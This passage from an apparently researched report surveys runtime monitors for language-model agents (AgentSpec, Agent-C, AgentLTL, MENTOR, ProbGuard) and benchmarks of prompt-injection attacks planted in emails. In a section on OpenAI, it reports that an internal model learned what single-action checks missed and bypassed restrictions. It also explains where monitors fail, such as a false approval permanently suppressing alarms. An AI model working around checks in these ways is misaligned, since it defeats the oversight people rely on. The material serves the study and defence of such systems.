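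A language model appears only in a final demonstration. Ferrando ran the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model, once in each of four scenarios. One run completed safely. In two others, the gate blocked a remediation, once because an approval was missing and once because it was stale. In the fourth, the remediation went ahead and the gate blocked a report containing a secret. The model could choose only among actions that made sense at that point in the workflow. These four runs show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often a model would attempt something unsafe or how often the gate would catch it.

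### The cost of a held call

Ferrando measured the framework's running time separately on a laptop, with monitors that responded immediately. Calling a guarded tool took 298 microseconds without a monitor, 574 with one and 1,167 with eight. A whole single-node LangGraph workflow took 223 microseconds without AgenticRV and 1,333 with the adapter and one monitor.

The first monitor on a guarded tool therefore adds 276 microseconds, more than a thousand times what the slowest Lustre observer of Kenwright and colleagues needs per tick. AgenticRV's figure includes creating and delivering events, while the Lustre figure excludes obtaining the inputs, so the comparison is unfair to AgenticRV. The added delay would take up over a quarter of a one-millisecond control period, but it matters little to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer. The measurements exclude Reelay's own computation,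 monitors on other machines and simultaneous calls, so a deployed gate may take considerably longer.

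## How well do temporal monitors work on language-model agents?

Ferrando's four runs with a live model were too few to show how often a gate helps, but other researchers have tested monitors on hundreds or thousands of agent runs. The monitors worked well when engineers wrote rules for a known task and the monitor had the information needed to check them. They did much worse when a few general rules had to separate attacks from ordinary work.

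### What each system lets an engineer write

AgentSpec has the simplest rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent transfers money, the software checks the recipient and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or make the model reconsider its plan. The conditions are Python functions that can read the user's request and the history so far, so they can depend on earlier calls. However, the language has no operators such as "once" or "since", so an engineer has to program that dependence by hand.

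Agent-C makes order part of the language. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use the example of a shop's customer-service agent, which must identify a customer before it opens an order. In simplified form:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    find_user_id_by_email has returned a user, and
    that user owns the order
```

Without the second condition, customers could identify themselves and then read somebody else's order. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's records, because the earlier calls may not contain that information. It also uses the records to check refunds, which may go only to the original payment method or a gift card.

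AgentLTL uses linear-time temporal logic. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each tool call with its name, arguments, result and position, and write formulas over these records. One of their examples is "every search is eventually followed by a citation". A search without a citation breaks this rule only once the run has ended, because the citation may still come until then. AgentLTL therefore splits the rules into two groups. Before each call it checks those that the trace so far can violate, and it leaves the rest until the run has ended. It then computes a compliance score from the weights that the engineer has given the rules:

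```
compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)
```

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a manual written for people, such as rules for business trips. In its example, employees must check the distance before booking, may not fly less than 500 kilometres, and may book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat left. Three cooperating language models translate the manual into two kinds of formula. Temporal logic covers the order of the tool calls, and separate constraints cover their arguments, such as the booking class. The formulas keep track of each route, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

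MENTOR also treats the booking itself as a duty. If the agent tries to finish while a duty is open, MENTOR blocks the attempt and returns a call that would help. It keeps doing this until the agent reaches a fixed limit on calls. An end-of-session event would reveal the missing booking only after the agent had stopped work.

The translation of the manual into formulas can be wrong, so one of the three models writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and the loop compares these labels with what the formulas imply. Agreement is some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but the same kind of model produced both the labels and the formulas.

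### Blocking a call or steering the model

AgentSpec and AgentLTL check a call only after the model has proposed all of it. Agent-C can act earlier, because a language model writes a call one piece, or token, at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Agent-C then uses a solver to check whether adding the unfinished call to the trace would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and draws again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. Commercial providers do not release all the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C rejects the whole call if it would break a rule and requests another.

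MENTOR first solves a game between the agent and its environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do for their shields. The solution identifies which calls are unsafe and which bring an open duty closer to completion.

This information can reach the agent in two ways. The prompt shield answers a blocked call with text that cites the relevant rule and suggests what to do first. If the agent tries to book a train at once, for example, the answer tells it to check the distance. The token shield also changes the probabilities while the model is writing. With p for a token's original probability, the new value before rescaling is:

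```
0            if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
p + η·b      if the token continues a call that makes progress
p            otherwise
```

The constant η sets the strength of the push. The counter b starts at 1 and grows each time the agent takes a step without making the helpful call. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because the shield treats each argument separately and two acceptable arguments may form an unacceptable combination.

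### Estimating risk before a violation

A monitor that waits for a violation, or for a call that would cause one, may leave too little time to react. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) therefore estimates how likely a run is to remain safe. In its example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving briefly is allowed, but it makes a violation more likely.

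ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". From recorded runs it counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the published example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps that started in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from state s then follows from the probabilities of its successors:

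```
safe(s) = 0                                  if s is unsafe
safe(s) = 1                                  if the run has ended safely
safe(s) = sum over s' of P(s'|s)·safe(s')    otherwise
```

Suppose an agent with the stove on turns it off with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the kitchen. If it leaves, it returns in time to finish safely with probability 0.7. Its chance of staying safe is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 in the kitchen and 0.7 outside. If ProbGuard is set to raise an alert when this chance falls below 0.9, it does so as soon as the agent walks out, up to ten minutes before a violation.

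For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard runs the Markov chain in lockstep with a small automaton that counts down the remaining ticks. This is the same construction as composing a program with its observer, except that a statistical model replaces the program.

Wang and Wei measured warning times with Apollo, a driving system that contains neural networks but no language model. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings. In one collision scenario, raising the required probability of safety from 0.3 to 0.7 moved the warning from 12.57 to 38.66 seconds before the violation. In a red-light scenario, the lower threshold gave only 0.01 seconds of warning, too little for a driver or program to react.

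ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven driving scenarios, but these came from a collection of situations that lead to violations, so the detection rate is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Wang and Wei learned each Markov chain from only 30 runs, far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires, and they present the test as a trial of usefulness, not a certification. The Markov assumption is also a problem for language-model agents, which choose actions based on the whole conversation. Two runs with the same facts about the stove may carry different risks if the user mentioned the stove in only one.

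### Safety and task success with the monitor running

All five systems have run alongside working agents. The table gives one or two results for each, without the monitor and with it.

| System | Agent and test | Safety or compliance | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | household robot, SafeAgentBench | hazardous tasks carried out: up to 78.57% in a category → 0% in all ten | safe tasks completed: 58.62% → 54.26% |
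| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tau-bench | rules followed: 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5, tau-bench | rules followed: 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| AgentLTL | seven models, artificial tools | compliance up for five, down for two | correct answers: up 1.9 points on average |
| MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini, airline tasks | counted together with task success | compliant in all five attempts: 34% → 61% |
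| ProbGuard | GPT-4o-mini, household tasks | unsafe behaviour down by 65.37% | 80.4% of the original completions kept |

Each test has its own tasks and definition of success, so the rows are not a ranking. Kamath and colleagues, for example, count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the rules. An unmonitored agent that issues a refund to the wrong account fails under this definition, and a monitor that turns such a case into a proper refund can raise the success rate. In a test that counts every completed task, preventing the same refund can lower the measured success rate.

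Tau-bench consists of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Agent-C is meant to guarantee that agents follow the rules as written, so its 100% score there confirms that the software works, but not that somebody has translated the shop's policy correctly. The comparison with other monitors on the same tasks is more informative. Across the open-weight models, whose probabilities are available, agents followed the rules 37.79% of the time without a monitor, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges the agent's actions, reached 73.8%.

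Success rates differed more. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B succeeded in 25.52% of cases on its own, 37.39% with AgentSpec, 53.31% with Agent-C and only 9.57% with DynaGuard. An agent with DynaGuard also opened a customer's order without first identifying the customer, the kind of mistake that a rule about the sequence of actions prevents.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a programming agent, giving the agent 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The published figure of over 90% fits these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault the instruction requested. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they found them harmless.

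These handwritten rules were based on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. To test less tailored rules, the study had OpenAI o1 write some from a tenth of the cases. Those rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For driving, rules that o1 wrote without any example scenarios prevented violations in only 5 of 8 scenarios, while handwritten rules prevented them in all 8.

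### When blocking makes an agent worse

AgentLTL's tests show most clearly that the reaction to a violation matters as much as the rule. Elkoussy and Perez built twelve kinds of task from artificial tools that do arithmetic, with 2 to 50 required calls. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings:

- the model works without interference;
- the software blocks a violating call and warns the model, but lets the same call through if the model repeats it;
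- the software blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The warnings helped the least compliant models most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance score rose from 0.596 to 0.867. The two models with the highest original scores fell slightly, Qwen3.5-397B from 0.909 to 0.896 and Qwen3-Next-80B from 0.874 to 0.829. Ending the run after repeated violations left three of the seven models less compliant than no enforcement did. Kimi-K2.6, for example, fell from 0.831 to 0.724. When a run ends early, the model can't make the remaining required calls and has no chance to recover.

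Most failures concerned the order of tool calls. Without enforcement, the models usually chose the right tools and arguments but passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on overall order. Answer accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model followed the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but had a compliance score of only 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered 43.3% correctly and had a compliance score of 0.874.

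Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the score as a reward alongside rewards for correct answers and for staying close to a reference solution. On the full set of tasks, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. This suggests that some violations happen because the model has not learned the procedure, which blocking alone would not teach it. The artificial tools always give exact results, so the figures may differ for tools that fail or return ambiguous text.

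MENTOR's results support the same conclusion. Anand and colleagues found that agents under AgentSpec and two other monitors often kept repeating a blocked call because the monitor gave them too little help finding a permitted one. With MENTOR's suggestions, GPT-5.4 mini improved in all four groups of tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark of workplace and customer-service manuals. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 55% to 64% on airline tasks but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, a difference smaller than the standard error of about six percentage points. Each group contains only 43 to 57 tasks.

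Neither of MENTOR's shields is better in every case. On banking tasks from another benchmark, AgentOrca, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 succeeded in all five attempts on 0% of tasks without a shield, 76% with the prompt shield and 43% with the token shield. But on MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the prompt shield's written advice, and the token shield raised its results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

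ProbGuard has a similar trade-off. Its milder mode adds a warning to the agent's prompt and leaves the choice to the model. Its strictest mode halts the agent and reduces unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but leaves more tasks unfinished.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

The five systems use rules made for a particular task, manual or kind of risk. A company with many agents might prefer a few general rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Kekatos and colleagues, tests how well such rules work on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. The study did not run the monitor with live agents, so it does not show what an agent would have done after a blocked call.

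Kekatos and colleagues write their rules in metric first-order temporal logic. Like the logic that Ulus uses, it puts time limits on operators for the past. It also has variables, so a rule can require an approval for this particular file or payee. For example, an export may require a consent for the same object within the last 24 hours:

```
alarm if   export(o) and not once[0,24] consent(o)
```

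MonPoly, an existing monitor for this logic, reads a formula and a log of timestamped events and reports every point where the formula applies. In a test log that Kekatos and colleagues wrote, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. AgenticRV's main experiment could not make this distinction because it counts steps.

The five general rules cover five kinds of risky action:

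- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- moving money;
- sending information out;
- operating a device or changing its settings.

All of them have the form "alarm if a risky action has no earlier approval". They have no tight time limit, so an old approval counts as much as a new one.

The recorded runs come from three collections. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one. AgentDojo contains office, travel and banking tasks. In its attacked runs, an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

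| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures come from GPT-4o, an older model from May 2024. Across 22 models in the same collection, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and alarms on harmless runs from 16.7% to 34.8%, so the problem is not limited to GPT-4o. Newer agents may still behave differently, whether or not they are under attack.

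The detection rate on R-Judge is low because many of its unsafe records involve bad advice, false information or a breach of privacy in the text itself. A rule about the order of actions can't detect harm in the meaning of a message.

### Why ordinary work sets off the alarm

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals at all. The user gives one instruction at the start, the agent works alone, and none of the 68 tools resembles a request for approval. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rule collapses:

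```
risky(a) and not once approved(a)     becomes     risky(a)
```

The monitor now raises an alarm at every risky type of action, as a list of keywords would. It flags an invoice payment as a financial transfer whether the user or an attacker requested it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flag 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. On travel tasks, which contain few actions of the five risky types, they flag 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

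None of the three collections has timestamps, so the logic's time limits can't be applied to them. STAC has a few approvals, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain explicit user permission before the harmful step, where it could make a difference.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from tau-bench to check whether agent records always lack approvals. Agents in tau-bench must get the user's confirmation before they change data, and conversations average about seven user turns. In 52.5% of the runs, the user explicitly permits a change before the agent makes it. Tau-bench would thus give the rules more approvals to use, although somebody would first have to identify them in the users' words, because no tool records them. Tau-bench also contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

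A monitor with a correct formula can still miss violations if its inputs are wrong. Kekatos and colleagues at first recognised approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". That string also occurs in "slack", a messaging service, so the monitor counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals and suppressed later alarms. After they corrected this and some similar errors, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

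The formula evaluation is more trustworthy than this data preparation, because four programs found the same number of STAC violations: MonPoly, a mathematically verified version of MonPoly, a separately developed monitor and the researchers' own program. But all four used the same prepared events, so none would have detected a tool placed in the wrong category.

### A payee with a history

A more specific rule can separate some attacks from ordinary work without any approvals. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent reads its mail, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run the money goes to a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In an attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The three calls are the same, so a monitor has to compare the payee with the earlier results:

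```
alarm if   transfer(p) and not once known_payee(p)
```

In GPT-4o's banking runs, this rule raises alarms on 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about money. Its detection rate is also lower, at 70.0% compared with 79.2%. Each figure is for a single rule, so they differ from the banking results for all five rules together.

The harmless sample has only 25 runs, so 44.0% and 24.0% are 11 and 6 runs. The pooled runs of all models give better evidence. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. It can't add any, because it fires only on transfers that the general rule also flags. A similar rule about email recipients reduced alarms on harmless office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

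Such rules rely on the record of earlier events, and a history that an attacker can write to is not evidence.

The payee rule also flags every first payment as suspicious, including legitimate payments to new suppliers. Asking the user to confirm new payees would resolve many of these cases, but in AgentDojo the user never gets another turn.

### How early the alarms come

The recorded runs show when a gate could have acted. In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, one of the five general rules fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7% a rule fired only at that call, and in 29.9% none fired. The early alarms came a median of one tool call before the final harmful call.

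In STAC, 11.8% of the chains triggered an alarm before the harmful step, 61.5% triggered one only at that step, and 26.7% triggered none. An alarm at the harmful step is still in time if the software holds the call until the monitor returns a result.

The early alarms are harder to interpret because the general rules also fire on ordinary emails and payments, so the user's own task may have triggered some of them. A gate that blocked only the earlier call would not necessarily have stopped the attack. To reliably stop it, the gate would have had to end the session or bring in a person, which would also have interrupted many harmless runs.

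### What share of the alarms would be real?

The collections contain far more attacks than most deployments would. Suppose that attackers succeed in 1 run out of 1,000, and that the rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 then contain a successful attack, and the rules flag about 70 of them. They also flag 29.3% of the 99,900 other runs, which is about 29,271. The share of real alarms is:

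```
   0.001 × 0.701
─────────────────────────────────  ≈  0.0024
0.001 × 0.701  +  0.999 × 0.293
```

So about 0.24% of the alarms are real, or roughly one in 420. If the one attacked run in 1,000 may also be a failed attempt, the share falls to about 0.12%, because the rules fired on only 34.3% of all attacked AgentDojo runs.

The payee rule has a lower alarm rate, but almost all of its alarms are still false. With detection at 70.0% and alarms on 24.0% of harmless runs, only about 0.29% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real at the same detection rate, the rule could fire on only about 0.07% of harmless runs, or one in 1,400. A test with 123 harmless runs is much too small to confirm such a rate, since even a rule that fires on 2% of harmless runs has an 8% chance of firing on none of the 123.

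An alarm is still some evidence of an attack, since it raises the probability of one by a factor of about 2.4. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically. Even review would be a problem, because people would have to examine more than a quarter of all runs.

The calculation also depends on the assumed rate of attacks. If 1 run in 10 contained a successful attack, about 21% of the alarms would be real. An agent that reads mail from strangers may therefore need a different monitor than an agent that works only with a company's own files.

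### Monitoring whole sessions at OpenAI

The tests above use benchmarks, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor in actual use, on an internal model that can work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI had relied on checks of individual actions and found them insufficient. In some sessions, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The model could also learn what a check overlooked and work around the check.

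OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction set by the user or the system. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue. Pausing is milder than ending the run, and the model can still finish its task after a false alarm.

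OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. This replay ran the model again, unlike the one by Kekatos and colleagues, so the model did not always attempt the same actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention over several weeks.

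This is useful evidence that single-action checks miss real problems, but weak evidence about how well the new monitor works. OpenAI evaluated its own system, changed the model's training at the same time, and published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. It does not explain whether the monitor applies written temporal rules or leaves the judgement to another model. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. Without the missing rates, outsiders cannot calculate what share of the monitor's interruptions was justified.

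## What can an observer establish about a learned component it cannot look inside?

OpenAI's session monitor has to judge whether a model is bypassing a restriction, but no variable in the software records this. For the six-metre rule, by contrast, the observer can read the gap as a number. Most questions about learned components fall between these two cases. An observer can always check a network's outputs against fixed limits. If it can also read the network's internal values, it can check whether the current input resembles the training data. It can't establish what a text means unless another learned component interprets the text first.

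### Limits on a network's commands

Suppose a neural network controls the car's acceleration. An observer can check at each tick that the command lies between −8 and 2 m/s² and differs from the previous command by at most 4 m/s². The set of permitted outputs is called an output envelope, and it may depend on the situation. For example, when the car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the envelope permits only full braking once the distance falls below the 35-metre limit. Simplex controllers and shields enforce such envelopes, which need no change when engineers retrain the network.

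*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. Its guardrail reads an agent's actions and replaces risky ones with safe ones, whatever model produced them. In simulated driving and e-commerce, it kept agents from colliding or going bankrupt while still letting them do their tasks. The guardrail is itself trained by reinforcement learning, so engineers have to test it like any other learned component.

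An envelope for commands is only as reliable as the observer's information about the situation. Suppose a car must brake when the gap ahead is below 35 metres, and a camera network estimates the gap at 40 metres when it is really 30. The observer permits the car to continue, although it should already be braking. If engineers know that a network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 metres, they can compensate by raising the limit to 40 metres.

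Such a margin doesn't help if the network misses the obstacle. To an observer that reads only the network's output, a missed obstacle looks the same as an empty road. By Ferrando's condition on what a monitor must tell apart, no such observer can be correct in both cases. A radar could distinguish them because its errors have different causes from the network's. If the network reports an obstacle that isn't there, the observer brakes unnecessarily, and again the output doesn't reveal the error.

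### Bounds on what no sensor measures

Some rules depend on quantities that the car doesn't measure, such as how hard the driver ahead is accelerating. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each of them while the system runs. Control engineers use the name "interval observer" for such a program. It estimates a system's state and gives no verdicts, but a synchronous observer can turn its bounds into one:

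```
satisfied at this tick    if the lower bound of the gap is at least 6
violated at this tick     if the upper bound of the gap is below 6
unknown                   otherwise
```

The last verdict differs from "not yet known" in LTL3, because later ticks may never reveal how large the gap was at this one.

To calculate the bounds, the program has to know what the neural network might do for a whole range of inputs. Consider a neuron that computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The smallest result combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The largest combines the largest a with the smallest b, which gives 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. Xiang applies this reasoning to whole layers. With W⁺ for the positive weights, W⁻ for the negative ones, c for the constants and φ for the function that the neurons apply to their sums:

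```
lower_out = φ(W⁺·lower_in + W⁻·upper_in + c)
upper_out = φ(W⁺·upper_in + W⁻·lower_in + c)
```

This works if the activation function φ never decreases, which is true of most common choices. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives bounds on the network's output. These bounds are always valid, but they may be wide. For example, if two neurons both pass on a and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two outputs as if they could vary independently.

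The interval observer then combines these bounds with the equations of motion and corrects them with each measurement. Engineers choose the strength of the correction in advance by solving linear inequalities. One group of inequalities ensures that the bounds never cross the true state, and another ensures that they settle to a limited width. Without the second group, the bounds could keep widening until they were useless, even though they would still contain the true state.

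If the network reads only measured values, the inequalities don't involve its weights, so the design is no harder for a large network than for a small one. Proving a network's properties before deployment scales much worse. Xiang mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which some properties took more than 100 hours to verify.

Xiang tested the method on a simulated cruise control with a small neural network. The interval observer received the speed of the following car, the gap and the difference in speed. It had only a range for the commanded acceleration of the car ahead, from −3 to 2 metres per second squared. In the published plots, the observer's bounds enclose the positions, speeds and accelerations of both cars throughout the run.

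This is limited evidence, as the simulated sensors have no errors. The guarantee of useful bounds also doesn't cover this example, which is the paper's main test, because the conditions for a limited width can't all hold. If both cars were 100 metres further along the road, every measurement would be the same, so any initial uncertainty about their location never shrinks. That doesn't affect a rule about the gap between the cars, which the radar measures directly.

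The method also requires the network's weights, the equations of motion and limits on every unknown input. All three are available for the cruise control. A language-model agent that repairs servers has no equations of motion, and its developers often cannot access the model's weights.

### Does the input resemble the training data?

When a camera network misses an obstacle, its internal values may still show that something is unusual. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from those the network learned from. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed a simple method in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2019). It uses the fact that many neurons output zero unless their inputs add up to a positive number, so each neuron is either off or on for a given image. The method has four steps:

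1. Choose a layer near the network's output.
2. Run the training images through the network. For each image it classifies correctly, record which neurons in that layer are on, and store the pattern under the image's class.
3. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons.
4. In operation, look up the current pattern under the class that the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

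Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the stored patterns for stop signs are 1101 and 1100. The network classifies a new image as a stop sign, and the image produces the pattern 1111. This pattern differs from 1101 in one neuron, so the monitor accepts it if γ is 1 and raises an alarm if γ is 0. The pattern 0010 differs from both stored patterns in at least three neurons, so it triggers an alarm for either value of γ.

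With 40 neurons there are about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so if γ is 0, many ordinary images will produce a new pattern. A larger γ reduces these false alarms but also makes the monitor accept more unusual images. Engineers have to choose γ using images kept out of training.

On-off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020) therefore stores ranges of values. If a neuron's output for stop signs lay between 2.0 and 3.1 during training, a value of 9.0 triggers an alarm, although the neuron is on in both cases. The ranges for several neurons together form a box, and the monitor checks whether the current values fall inside it.

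A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose two neurons both take values between 1 and 2 for clean stop signs, and between 8 and 9 for dirty ones. A box around all of these values would also accept (5, 5), which is far from anything in training. Henzinger and colleagues divide the values into clusters, then draw a box around each cluster.

False alarms accumulate quickly across neurons. If a neuron's range is set by 1,999 training images, the value for a new image of the same kind is equally likely to hold any rank among the 2,000 values. The chance that it sets a new maximum or minimum is at most 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%. With 40 neurons, the chance that at least one value falls outside its range can reach 4%. For a camera that takes two pictures a second, that could mean an alarm every 12 or 13 seconds on ordinary roads. Engineers can avoid this by enlarging the boxes a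 little, but this has the same drawback as a larger γ.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An alarm from such a monitor means only that the input is unfamiliar. The network may still classify that input correctly, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it, and it may misclassify a familiar-looking image without any alarm being raised.

Suppose a network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 images, and the monitor flags 60% of the misclassified images and 5% of the others. The monitor then raises 120 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 20% of its alarms concern a mistake, and it misses the other 80 mistakes. These rates are invented, but the same calculation is necessary with real ones, because a report that gave only the detection rate would leave out the 490 false alarms.

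A monitor on a late layer also depends on what the earlier layers pass on. If they turn a white lorry and a bright sky into nearly the same values, no pattern or box can separate the two.

Checking for unfamiliar input is less helpful with language models, since most long prompts contain text that nobody has written before. An observer can instead check whether an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2026) tests this with altered wording, categories and spelling, and proposes the method for cases where formal methods are infeasible. The method cuts the time for a check from hours to minutes, which is still long for a gate that must run before every tool call. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, so a stable answer isn't necessarily correct.

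### Exact logic over uncertain facts

None of these methods can establish that a report reveals a secret. A search for a fixed string can't either if the report paraphrases the secret. To cover such cases, or the unsafe messages in R-Judge, a monitor needs atomic propositions about meaning, which a trained classifier or a second language model usually has to supply.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system with rules about conversations, as a temporal logic for what has happened up to the current point. A typical rule would be that an assistant may discuss an account only after the customer has confirmed their identity. The operator "once" expresses "after" exactly, but a person or another component has to decide whether "Yes, that's my address" counts as a confirmation.

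*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) explicitly divides this work between a labeller and a monitor. The labeller reads the inputs and outputs so far and lists the atomic propositions that are true. The monitor then uses the list to rewrite the formula. If the rule is "something must be picked up and later put down", the monitor reduces it to "something must be put down" once the labeller reports a pick-up. The remaining formula is short enough for a person to read, and the software can also translate it into English and add it to the agent's prompt.

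Alamdari and colleagues prove that the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it never reports a false proposition or omits a relevant one. They also measured how close language models come to this in three simulated environments. The table shows three of their six models:

| Labeller | Deliveries by truck | Cooking | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
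| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In the truck environment, the much larger models are hardly better than Qwen-7B, so a stronger labeller is not always the remedy. The errors may come from the description of the propositions or from missing information, but the figures alone aren't enough to tell. They also combine missed facts with invented ones, which affect a rule differently.

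Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of using language models to check whether agents had followed rules about the order of events. Small models that only labelled facts for a monitor found violations more reliably than the largest models judging whole logs by themselves, even though the labelling was imperfect. The judges did not reliably improve when they received a perfect list of facts for every step, so their main difficulty was reasoning about time.

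A further experiment isolated this difficulty by asking models to decide whether one event eventually followed another in artificial logs of coloured shapes and animals. Smaller models became less accurate when the events were about ten or more steps apart, and did little better than guessing at larger distances. The strongest models handled distances of up to 1,000 steps but lost accuracy when the formula had many branches. The distance makes no difference to a program that stores one bit for "once".

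The models in the first comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge whole logs better. The comparison also can't show whether the formulas capture the rules as people meant them, because the correct answers came from the same monitor, given perfect labels. MENTOR's automatic translation of manuals is another possible source of such errors.

*Grounded Continuation* (2026) has the same structure without temporal logic. Its verifier keeps a map of which statements in a conversation depend on which others. If a user withdraws a budget limit, the verifier finds every recorded conclusion that relied on it. The paper proves that this search is exact, but only for the dependencies recorded in the map. If the software never recorded that a hotel suggestion depended on the budget, the suggestion stays in place after the user withdraws the limit.

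Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* argues for combining language models with runtime verification because the models are good at recognising patterns but make mistakes and offer no formal guarantees. A designer can at least stop the model from overruling the checks that are certain. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for an assistant in a car. Its software checks each reply before the driver hears it and each tool call before the car carries it out. Some checks produce definite findings, and others produce only suspicions. A language model may confirm or dismiss the suspicions, but it cannot dismiss a definite finding or add one of its own.

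### Where a wrong label does harm

The same classifier error can cause a false alarm in one rule and a missed violation in another. Take the rule "no report may reveal a secret unless a person has approved it":

```
alarm if   reveals_secret and not once approved
```

| Classifier's mistake | Effect on the monitor |
|---|---|
| misses a secret | misses the violation |
| reports a secret that isn't there | raises a false alarm if there is no approval |
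| misses an approval | raises a false alarm at a permitted report |
| reports an approval that nobody gave | misses this violation and all later ones |

The last mistake is the most serious because "once" never becomes false again. Suppose the classifier wrongly finds an approval in 0.1% of messages, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one invented approval in n messages is:

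```
1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ        for n = 1,000:   1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

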